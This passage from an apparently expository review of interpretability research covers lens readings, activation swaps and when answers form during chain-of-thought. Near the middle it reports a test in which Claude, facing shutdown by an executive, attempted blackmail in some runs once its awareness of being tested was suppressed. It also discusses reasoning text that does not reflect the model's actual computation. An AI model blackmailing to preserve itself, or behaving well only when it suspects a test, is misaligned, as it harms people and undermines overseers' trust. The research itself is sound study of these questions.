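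x′ = x − (x · d(old)) d(old) + s |x · d(old)| d(new)

where s sets the strength. If a cell contains 3 units of "Texas" and s is 4, the edit removes those 3 units and adds 12 of "California".

The directions can come from the logit lens or the J-lens. Again leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens scores a word as u · x, where u is the word's row in W, so the direction is u. The J-lens score is u · (J(l) · x), which equals (J(l)ᵀ u) · x, so the direction is J(l)ᵀ u. In Gemma, these two directions for the same word are nearly at right angles in the lower layers. Their average cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

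The logit lens's and J-lens's directions also have different effects. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma five example questions and answers about capitals, followed by "France". To make the model say "Tokyo" outright, they added the direction for "Tokyo" to the last token's cell. This kind of edit worked on at least 90% of items from layer 7 upwards with the logit lens's direction, but only from layer 28 with the J-lens's.

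Swapping "France" for "Japan" at the country's own token, and leaving the model to work out the capital, gave the opposite result. The J-lens direction redirected 73% of pairs at layer 20, compared with 2% for the logit lens direction and none for a random edit of the same size. So the logit lens direction works better for setting what the model outputs at a token, and the J-lens direction for changing what later tokens read from it.

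Even the J-lens swap often fails where the cell clearly matters, so a failed swap doesn't show that the model ignores the cell. For antonyms and English–French translation, the swap worked on at most 7% of pairs, while pasting in the new word's whole cell worked on 80% to 88%. The J-lens ranks these words only about 200th at their own tokens in the lower layers. Zahedi and colleagues suspect that the averaging is the cause, because "France" does much the same thing in most texts, while "flat" has 24 dictionary senses whose effects conflict.

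### Where Gemma uses "Texas"

Zahedi and colleagues wrote 46 two-step prompts about American cities, states and capitals, and 51 about cities elsewhere, with the country as the intermediate step. They analyzed only the prompts Gemma answered correctly, which were 25 of the American ones and 30 of the others.

At the city token, the J-lens ranks the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7. The logit lens does so only from layer 22, so it would miss the state in most of the layers where the state is readable. As a control, the researchers looked for a wrong state from another item, and neither lens ever ranked it in the top five at that token.

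"Texas" is also readable at the last token, "is". It enters the J-lens's top five at layer 23, and "Austin" follows at layer 26. The state came before the capital in 92% of the American items, at median layers of 23 and 27. The wrong state appeared at the last token in at most 16% of items at any layer.

The edits show that the two columns have different roles. At layer 21, using J-lens directions at a strength of 4 to swap the state at the city token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. For cities outside the US, swapping the country at layer 18 redirected the answer in 98% of pairs. A strength of 4 adds more "California" than there was "Texas" to begin with, but the swap doesn't depend on this exaggeration. Copying the whole cell from the prompt about the other city worked about as often without it. Random edits never worked.

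Swapping "Dallas" for "Oakland" instead of "Texas" for "California" was less effective, at 65% for American cities and 85% for others. This suggests that the later computation depends more on the state or country than on the city's name.

The same state or country swap at the last token redirected at most 8% of the American pairs and 22% of the others, regardless of layer. On the Dallas prompt, the swap made the model answer "California".

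To find where the work moves from one column to the other, the researchers copied whole cells from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, one at a time. At every layer up to 24, copying the city's cell changed the answer and copying the last token's cell had no effect. From layer 25 on, the effects were reversed. They call this switch the handoff. Attention in layer 25 reads the cells left by layer 24, so the decisive transfer must take place in layer 25. After that, the answer no longer depends on the city's column. In the simpler prompts about France and Japan, the handoff comes earlier, at about layer 21 or 22.

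Together, the readings and edits give this picture for the Dallas prompt:

| Cells | "Texas" in the J-lens list | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas", up to layer 24 | In the top five from layer 6 | Copying the cell changes the answer at every layer; swapping the state at layer 21 gives "Sacramento" |
| "Dallas", from layer 25 | Top word from layer 28 | Copying the cell has no effect |
| "is", layers 23 and 24 | In the top five | Copying the cell has no effect |
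| "is", from layer 25 | Top word at layer 25, before "Austin" takes over | Copying the cell changes the answer; swapping the state gives "California" |

So one step can be readable in several cells while the model uses it mainly in one column, and there only over a range of layers. A strong reading may even come too late to matter, as in the "Dallas" column, where "Texas" becomes the top word only at layer 28, three layers after the column stopped affecting the answer. In the lowest layers, copying the city's cell may change the answer just by bringing in the name "Oakland", before the model has worked out which state the city is in.

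Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token. The first claim is well supported, though random edits don't rule out that the "California" direction contains a little "Sacramento". Gurnee and colleagues found that, in Claude models, swapping the intermediate step takes effect at lower layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that swapping the intermediate step does more than insert the answer.

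The second half goes further than the evidence. Copying the cell at layer 25 over "is" was enough to change the answer, one layer before "Austin" entered the J-lens's top five, so something in that cell already determined the capital. It might have been the capital in a form that neither lens detects, or the state in a form that the J-lens direction misses, as happened with antonyms. The failed swaps do show that the model does not use the readable "Texas" over "is" to find Austin.

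It may instead compete with the final answer. In most of its mistakes on these questions, Gemma gives the intermediate entity, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa, and the swap over "is" produced the same kind of mistake. Pan and colleagues report a similar finding by Yu and colleagues, who traced two-step errors to high layers in which the intermediate entity outweighs the final answer.

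### Shortcuts and small samples

Cities outside the United States differ at the last token, where the capital appears in the J-lens list at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of items. Zahedi and colleagues point out that a memorised link between the city and the capital would produce this pattern. Such links are common in other models. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found no internal representation of the bridge entity for questions prone to shortcuts. Accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed the questions that allowed a shortcut.

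But a purely memorised link can't explain why swapping the country redirected 98% of these pairs. The model might have both routes, with the edit strengthening the one through the country. Or attention might fetch the capital directly from the country information in the city's column, so the country wouldn't need to appear before the capital at the last token. The order in which words appear in one column is therefore weaker evidence about the route than the swaps are, though even the swaps don't show which route the model takes without an edit.

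The samples are small. The 40 American pairs reuse the same 25 cities, and the 95% interval around the 92% runs from 82% to 100%. The study covers one model, one prompt format for each task and only single-token answers. It also leaves out the questions Gemma got wrong, where a late or missing first step would be most likely to show up.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

In Gemma's last column, the capital became readable about four layers after the state, and in Opus the gap between 21 and 42 was about 8% of the model's depth. If each step takes several layers, we might expect problems with more steps to use more layers. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2025 that found no sign of this. Csordás and colleagues found that the upper half of the layers adds much less to the residual stream than the lower half,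 and saw no evidence that later layers combine the results of earlier steps. Hu and colleagues found no systematic difference in depth use between easier and harder problems.

Curth and colleagues argue that these measurements were too coarse, partly because they averaged over all the tokens of an answer. Their test uses short family stories like "Ann has a son, Ben. Ben has a sister, Cara. Therefore, Cara is Ann's". The answer is one token, and each extra relation adds a step. They generated 100 stories at each length from two to ten relations, and applied the logit lens to the last token in models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

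In all the models, words for family relations became readable about two thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer started to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference, but they also solved few of the stories, so there was less to measure. An answer can also emerge and then disappear. On stories with ten relations, the right answer ranked first up to half the time in Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers but only 10% of the time at the output, where a blank line like those in fill-in exercises often ranked higher. The researchers think this may be because the model was trained with a different prompt format.

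The researchers also used patching to measure when information moves between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, for instance from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. Then they ran the changed story with one cell pasted in from the original and calculated how far the original answer came back:

recovery = (d(patched) − d(changed)) / (d(original) − d(changed))

Here d is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Recovery from patching the changed word falls once later tokens have picked up the information, while recovery from patching the last token rises once the information has arrived there, as in Gemma's handoff.

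In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at lower layers. It also reached the last token earlier on average, though not in stories with a more varied mix of relations. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for these models limited because there were at most 30 stories for each model and length.

The pattern is clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that the researchers trained further on the task. When training could change all the weights, answers to harder stories emerged at higher layers, and the models used much more of their depth to combine relations. But they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in their training. When training could change only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. They also used more layers to combine relations in longer stories,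 but their answers became readable at about the same depth regardless of length. The researchers suggest that the fully retrained models may have learned to use all their layers on stories of the lengths in their training, which would leave no spare layers for longer ones.

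## Is there one privileged place or format for reasoning?

The intermediate steps in the last section appeared in different columns and at different heights of the grid, but they may still share a format. A model could write the results it reasons with in one format that many of its later layers can read, and keep the rest of its work in other forms. A researcher who knew that format could look for reasoning there and ignore most of what each cell contains.

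Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) makes the strongest case for a privileged format. Gurnee and colleagues start from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a person can report information or reason with it deliberately only once it has entered a small shared workspace that many of those processes can read. They argue that language models have something that works similarly, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

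### What the J-space is

The proposed format consists of J-lens directions, one for each vocabulary entry at each layer. Defining it as any combination of these directions would be too broad. A model with 250,000 vocabulary entries and 2,560 numbers per cell has about a hundred directions per dimension at each layer, so some combination of them could reproduce almost any cell.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at once, and only in positive amounts:

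J-space part of x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with each a ≥ 0

Here v₁ to vₖ are the J-lens directions that together come closest to the cell x. The rest of the cell lies outside the J-space. The number of directions, k, is usually no more than 25 because, in measurements of a typical middle-layer cell, J-lens directions beyond about the 25th improve the match no more than random ones do. The directions for one cell may include "Texas" and "capital" while those for its neighbour are entirely different, so the J-space is not a fixed set of positions within the vector.

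The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's cells. If the model still reasons mainly with this part, that is a good reason to call it privileged.

### Swapping one word for another

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The intermediate step is "spider". To test whether the model uses this step, the researchers swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's cells.

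They first have to measure how much of each word a cell contains. The two directions overlap, so measuring them one at a time would count the shared part twice. Instead, they find the pair of amounts, c(spider) and c(ant), whose combination comes closest to the cell. Then they exchange the two:

x′ = x + (c(ant) − c(spider)) v(spider) + (c(spider) − c(ant)) v(ant)

For example, take a cell with just three numbers, (3.6, 0.8, 5), and let v(spider) be (1, 0, 0) and v(ant) be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The cell contains 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", plus a 5 that belongs to neither. After the swap, it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", so it becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5). Sonnet then runs its remaining layers and answers "6".

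Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step prompts, each time replacing the intermediate step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap can also change a plan. Sonnet had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "night". Replacing its planned rhyme, "fight", with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

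These swaps show that J-lens directions can carry a step, but the rest of the cell might carry it equally well. To compare the two, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate step without using the J-lens. They averaged cells from prompts that hint at the same thing in different ways and subtracted the average for all the intermediate steps. They then split the result into a J-space part, with about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder, and swapped each on 90 prompts:

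| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder works through the J-space. Later layers might compute the new concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, most of the effect disappeared.

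Besides closing off a route, holding the J-space fixed keeps the original step in place while the rest of the cell points to the new one. The 6% therefore reflects which part has more influence when the two conflict, and the model might still draw on both when they agree. The J-space also has a built-in advantage, since the J-lens picks out directions that influence what the model says. But the lens picks the "ant" direction for its effect on the word "ant", not on "6", which is what the swap produced. If the model reasons with the whole representation equally, it is hard to explain why a small fraction outweighs the rest.

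### One word for many questions

If the format is shared, the same edit should work however the model has to use the word. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 16 question templates, including ones about a country's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap (such as "France" to "China") in each. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the edit was twice as strong. This modestly supports the idea of a format that any later process can use.

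Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Swaps mostly failed when the original word's direction was already weak in the cell. Sonnet may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number words. The paper leaves both possibilities open, and either could explain why swapping 4 or 17 had so little effect on the calculation in the last section.

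The model's weights provide separate evidence. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies them from token to token with little distortion. The researchers tested these heads by planting a concept in the user's message and asking the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Sonnet normally named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they switched off the top 1% of these heads. Switching off the same number of random heads did not cause a similar drop.

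### Work that bypasses the J-space

Some tasks are unaffected when a swap changes the relevant word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet short passages that never named their language, and swapped, for example, "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a similar test, they used text with lines of regular length and swapped character counts in the forties for counts in the sixties.

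| Task | Is the fact in the J-lens list? | Does the swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language, or answer a question that depends on it | Yes | Nearly always |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Rarely |
| Notice a sentence in a different language | Yes | Rarely |
| Give the length of a line, or the first letter of that number | Yes | Reliably |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | Almost never | No |

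The language test used only eight passages and the other test eleven, but the contrast is sharp. The model needs some representation of the language to continue in Spanish, so it apparently has the fact in more than one form, and the task determines which form it uses. The second and third rows also show information that is readable in the J-space but not used from there.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that bypass the J-space as automatic and the others as flexible. They acknowledge that they can't predict which group a new task will fall into, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not depending on the J-space. But that would make it true by definition that flexible reasoning passes through the J-space. Testing that claim requires an independent way to tell which tasks are flexible.

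### Removing the strongest directions

In a broader experiment, the researchers tried to suppress the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions in every cell across a band of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the ten most likely next tokens in the unedited run, so that the edit wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer. The edit removes only part of the J-space, since a typical cell has about 25 active directions.

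With the heaviest edit, Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, on judging sentiment or grammar, or on finding an answer in a passage. It did worse than the smaller, unedited Haiku 4.5 on analogies, trivia questions, simple ciphers, translation, summaries and sonnets.

The split between damaged and unaffected tasks does not quite match the split between reasoning and other tasks. In most of the unaffected tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies from the prompt, while in most of the damaged ones it has to produce its own words. Removing word-linked directions may therefore mainly make words harder to find. Results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, count against this explanation, because the edit did much less damage when Sonnet wrote out its working than when it answered directly,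 though the working requires many more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text then holds the results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

### Why a shared format is not a location

Even if this format is privileged, reasoning isn't confined to one place. In Claude, J-lens lists behave like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the way up the layers, which covers more than half of the layers at every token position. Each layer also has its own J-lens directions, although the pattern of similarities between words stays much the same across this range.

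The contents also change from token to token. The researchers had a model read lists of 80 words and checked which of them were in the J-lens's top 25 at each comma. With unrelated words, only about six of the words already read appeared somewhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, the top 25 soon included animals the model had not yet read, so it was probably representing the category rather than remembering each word. When the list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

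So finding a word in the J-space leaves open which cell the model uses, as the two readable copies of "Texas" in Gemma showed.

The boundaries of the format are uncertain too. Gurnee and colleagues have no principled way to separate the workspace from the top layers, where the model prepares its next word. In the lowest third of the layers, J-lens lists are mostly noise. *R-Lens* presents a modified lens intended to be more faithful in the lower layers. This lens finds known intermediate steps more often than the J-lens does in larger models, though not in the smallest ones, so some of the noise may come from the J-lens itself.

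A J-lens list also has no grammar, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell from the list which of them belong together or how. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

### What happens in other models

An outside researcher reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and regards the J-space as a rough approximation of it.

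The reviewer also considers a simpler explanation for the two-step results. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the word "champagne" might activate a general direction for French things. Combined with a direction for capital cities, activated in parallel, this could produce "Paris" without the model first working out "France". The reviewer thinks this unlikely in Claude, because in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate step changes the output more than swapping the answer does. If "France" and "Paris" both worked through a shared French direction, the two swaps should be about equally effective.

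But the reviewer's own test of two-step facts on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, gave the opposite result, with swapping the answer always the more effective edit. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs as closely related as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic experiments also failed to replicate, which might be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. Other experiments did better. Swaps had a weak effect on what Qwen reported, and telling it to keep a concept in mind while copying a text was moderately successful at bringing the concept into the J-lens list. So there is some evidence outside Claude that word-linked intermediate representations exist, but the evidence that models use them in series is less consistent.

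Another test, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on two small GPT-2 models by a self-described beginner. The logit lens predicted the next token better than the J-lens at every layer of the smaller model and at all but one layer of the other. That matches Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens is poor at this. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens after the next one, which is more surprising because the method averages over effects on later tokens. The post doesn't test intermediate steps or swaps, so it provides little evidence about whether the J-space carries reasoning.

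### Concepts longer than one token

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (August 2026), Gong, Huang and Wang try to remove the J-lens's restriction to single tokens with a method called Concept Lens. In one example, they prompt a model for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon" and the intermediate step is "black hole", but the J-lens shows only "black".

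Concept Lens first takes high-ranking words from the J-lens list and has the model complete each one into a concept, with the original prompt as context. For example, "black" might become "black hole". It then inserts each candidate concept into a fixed text with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by a statement that the capital of France is Paris. Only the candidate varies, so differences in the cells over the Paris sentence should come from it. Concept Lens averages these differences into a direction for the concept, converts that direction to the layer under study, and ranks it against ordinary words by how well it matches the original cell.

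To check that these directions represent the right concepts, Gong and colleagues gave the model 500 single-token words, each split into two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". In at least 98% of cases, the resulting direction was closest to the J-lens direction of the whole word. The first piece's direction, or the average of both pieces' directions, matched the whole word at most 67% of the time.

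They then tested the whole method on 2,400 prompts with hidden multi-token steps, in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept reached the top ten at some layer in the middle band for 36.6% of prompts, or 54.5% when they built the method on the R-lens. With an earlier extension by Anthropic, which needs a list of concepts in advance, the figure was 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for at least 80% of prompts in every model, so many failures occur because the first stage doesn't produce the right concept as a candidate.

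The model rereads the prompt during that first stage, so the candidates partly reflect what it can work out from rereading it. Only the second stage ties a concept to the original cell. But Gong and colleagues also swapped the directions they had derived, and the answers shifted towards the replacement concepts. This suggests that the restriction to single tokens comes from the J-lens and that the models' own format extends to concepts longer than one token.

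### Does one direction control reasoning?

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its cells while it writes. Even if adding one direction makes the model reason at greater length or get more answers right, that doesn't show that the reasoning is located in that direction, because a direction can control how much a model reasons without containing anything the model reasons about.

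Suppose a direction makes a model write longer chains of thought. Each extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers, so it might solve more problems. The same direction could help with both the Dallas question and the cup puzzle, though it contains neither "Texas" nor the order of the cups. A gain in length or accuracy is therefore evidence that the direction controls the model's reasoning, but not that it holds a particular step. To show that, a researcher has to swap in a different step and get the answer it implies, such as "6" when the new step is "ant".

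Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes an experiment by the reviewer and two students on four such phrases, which rank highly in J-lens lists after ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explains the pun. When the researchers steered against the four phrases' directions, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The directions seem to influence whether the model looks for a second meaning, but they don't contain that meaning.

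Even the influence is uncertain. The researchers chose prompts in which the phrases were prominent, and removing the directions had little effect, so they had to push the cells in the opposite direction. That might have disrupted the model in some other way.

Edits can also change style. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens directions from part of the middle band, Claude still wrote fluently about its own stream of consciousness and about another person's feelings, but in a detached, mechanical tone. Someone who judged reasoning by how reflective the text sounds could easily mistake this change in tone for a loss of thought.

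In longer outputs, an edit to a model's activations may take effect through the text the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a test in which it is an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In 71% of runs, Claude wrote in its reasoning that this was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped keep Claude from attempting blackmail.

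*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* offers a less interesting explanation. The edit may make the model less likely to write those words, so that later forward passes process a chain of thought without them. The directions would then change the decision by changing the text. Two-step prompts avoid this problem because the model answers with its next token, before it has written any reasoning.

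## Is the answer formed before, during or after the written reasoning?

Suppose a user asks a model to think step by step and name the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. The model might compute "Canberra" in its layers while it processes the question, before writing any reasoning. It might compute "Canberra" only after writing "Australia". Or the written reasoning might not determine the answer, and the model might compute it in the forward pass that follows.

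### Three ways to date an answer

One way to find when the answer forms is to apply a lens or a probe to each column of the grid and look for the first column where the answer can be decoded. If that column is over the question, the answer can't have come from text the model writes later. But the model may not use that answer, as with the readable "Texas" over "is" in Gemma. A lens can also miss an answer that is there. A model that has only worked out that it needs a capital may rank many capitals highly, so researchers have to compare the right answer with plausible wrong ones.

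Another way to find when the answer forms is to interrupt the chain of thought and force an answer. Lanham and colleagues used this method in 2023 to test whether models rely on their written reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a current version, in which the researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning after step i, add the opening words of an answer, and record how the model completes it. Repeating this at every step gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. If the series is B, D, B, B, the final answer already appears at A₀ but only becomes stable from A₂.

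A forced answer is the one the model would give if stopped at that point, but it may not have worked that answer out already. The words added to prompt it trigger new forward passes, which the model can use to solve the problem or to guess. On a question with four options, a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

Researchers can also alter the chain, for instance by changing a number, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on the text. If it doesn't, the model may already have had the answer, but it may also have corrected the error or found the answer stated elsewhere in the chain. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested models by stopping them after the first step. Of the trials that ended correctly, fewer than 5% had the right answer at that point. Yet when the models were given a finished chain, they tended to repeat its stated answer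 and largely ignore the steps. So altering an early step in a finished chain may have no effect even if the model needed that step while writing the chain.

### Answers that are readable before the first word

Zahedi and colleagues used decoding on 400 questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answered step by step. On the opera house question, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written "Australia". To see how common this is, they checked whether a lens ranked the answer first in any cell before the reasoning began, using the 258 questions that Gemma answered correctly, and did the same for a plausible wrong answer. The ranges below cover the logit lens and the J-lens.

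| Type of question | Correct, out of 100 | Right answer ranked first before the reasoning | Wrong answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (one fact) | 80 | 89–92% | At most 5% |
| Multi-hop (two facts about a celebrity's country of birth) | 44 | 39–43% | At most 5% |
| Serial (deduction, or tracking changes in a story) | 73 | 53–63% | At most 5% |
| Ordering (arranging objects from clues) | 61 | 5–7% | 16–20% |

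Searching every cell gives a lens many chances to find a word, so the comparison with wrong answers matters. In the first three groups, the right answer came first far more often than the wrong one, so the lenses were not just finding the kind of word the question calls for. The lenses showed no sign of the right answer for ordering puzzles. The higher rate for wrong answers on these puzzles doesn't mean that Gemma leaned towards them, because where a question had several plausible wrong answers, the researchers counted whichever ranked highest.

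Serial questions take several steps, yet their answers were readable early more often than answers that combine two facts. The number of steps a person would take therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so they don't know whether Gemma used the early answers. It might carry "Canberra" forward from the question, work it out again from the written "Australia", or do both. They suggest swapping the answer in the question's cells to see whether this changes the reasoning or only the final answer. Until someone tries this, the figures show how often an answer was available before the written steps, but not how often the steps were unnecessary.

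### Arithmetic that waits for the written steps

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) combined decoding with patching in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave the model problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", along with three worked examples of how to set out its reasoning, so it wrote "B = 2 + 3, B = 5" and then "A = 1 + 5, A = 6".

For each variable, the researchers trained a separate linear probe at every token and layer. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising, for example, that 2 + 3 is 5.

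In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe anywhere before the written reasoning identified the value of B in 50.5% of problems and that of A in 17.9%. During the reasoning, both figures rose to at least 97%, and each value became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. The other eight models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. When the problem included a variable that wasn't needed for the answer, its value was readable in at most 44% of cases at any point, so Qwen apparently didn't compute every value it could.

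The 50.5% for B is still well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. To test whether Qwen used this early information, the researchers replaced the cells over one equation, four layers at a time, with cells from another problem. Replacing the cells over "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on the value Qwen wrote for B, though some other models showed a weak effect. Replacing cells in the chain did change the results. Each step depended mainly on the most recent equation that stated what it needed.

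But the researchers kept the text of the chain fixed and let the model generate only the value they were testing. Because the chain repeated the sum "2 + 3", the model hardly needed the earlier cells. The patches therefore show that the model relies on the chain when it is there, but not what the model could do without one. Kudo and colleagues also do not address whether the cells over the question influence what the model writes in the chain.

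As we saw, Claude Opus 4.5 did a three-step calculation within a single forward pass when it had to answer at once. So a model that forms its answer late may have been able to form it earlier. The worked examples in this study may have encouraged the models to do each sum only when they reached it in the written reasoning.

### Larger reasoning models

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On questions with four options, ordinary linear probes predicted the model's final choice at close to chance. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give the cells at different tokens, did much better. The researchers compared these probes with forced answers and with a monitor, a separate language model that read the chain so far and reported whether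 it had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the chain, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

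In 215 of 522 MMLU chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. When asked about the term "New World Order", for example, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. The probe can't show that the text serves no purpose, as this word suggests, because checking an answer that turns out to be right also leaves that answer unchanged.

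Other chains did change course. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%, but its prediction switched to another option when R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were about half as frequent per step in MMLU chains where the probe was confident throughout. But the researchers found no consistent relationship between when such remarks appeared and when the probe's prediction shifted.

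When the answer forms also depends on the model's size. In smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the final answer to MMLU questions was harder to decode at the start of the written reasoning than in larger models. A smaller model may need to reason through questions that a larger one can answer from memory.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence in three open models with 14 to 26 billion parameters. They kept only questions that the model got wrong without a chain, so their results can't tell us how often an answer is available from the start. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i, the change produced by that sentence is

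Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence. If confidence runs 0.20, 0.25, 0.90, 0.92, the boundary is the sentence that raised it from 0.25 to 0.90. In 3,119 chains by gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually emerged in one jump.

Before the jump, the models sometimes gave other answers with high confidence and later dropped them. Chains with such interim answers were more than twice as long as those without, which is good evidence that the early part of the chain helped produce the answer. After the jump, the forced answer was largely settled, though the models often kept hedging and rechecking. Gemma-4-26B typically reached this point after 13% to 23% of its chain and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the set of questions.

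The researchers then altered numbers in the reasoning chains gpt-oss-20b wrote for AIME 2025 problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the chain, the answer stayed intact in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text in place, it stayed intact in 95%. Changing half the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%.

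Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. The 95% figure supports this conclusion better than the 72% figure does. Heavy changes to the later text altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the model still uses that text. It may not need the text, though, since false numbers can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them. The comparison also makes changes to the later text look less harmful, because the model could still fall back on an intact first part, whereas in the other runs it had only the damaged part.

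Boppana and colleagues found that the point at which a model commits to its answer depends on the question's difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family matters more. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Much of the early commitment in the Boppana study comes from easy questions that a model answers without reasoning, and the Scalena study excludes those questions.

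### Judgements that shift along the way

In forecasting, a model's answer often seems to be available before it writes any reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the answer a model gives when forced to respond before reasoning with the answer it gives most often when it reasons freely. The two answers matched on 67% of test questions, but on only 56% of those from the first quarter of 2026. For about two thirds of questions, reasoning mainly raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely. Reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in training.

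A match doesn't prove that the model kept its first answer throughout, because it could have moved away and come back. The verdicts in a small legal project do move. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz spent five days studying how models reason about invented criminal cases. Taraz interrupted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after each sentence with the word "VERDICT:" and recorded

leaning = score for "innocent" − score for "guilty"

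The scores are the model's logits, so a leaning of 2 means that the model gives "innocent" about seven times the probability of "guilty".

In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat, and he said it was for his own use. The model's leaning jumped towards guilty after a sentence about the large quantity and the drug paraphernalia. It swung back after the next sentence, which noted the man's explanation that the scale was for dieting and the bags were for food. In some cases the leaning reversed partway through, and large shifts occurred even in the last few sentences.

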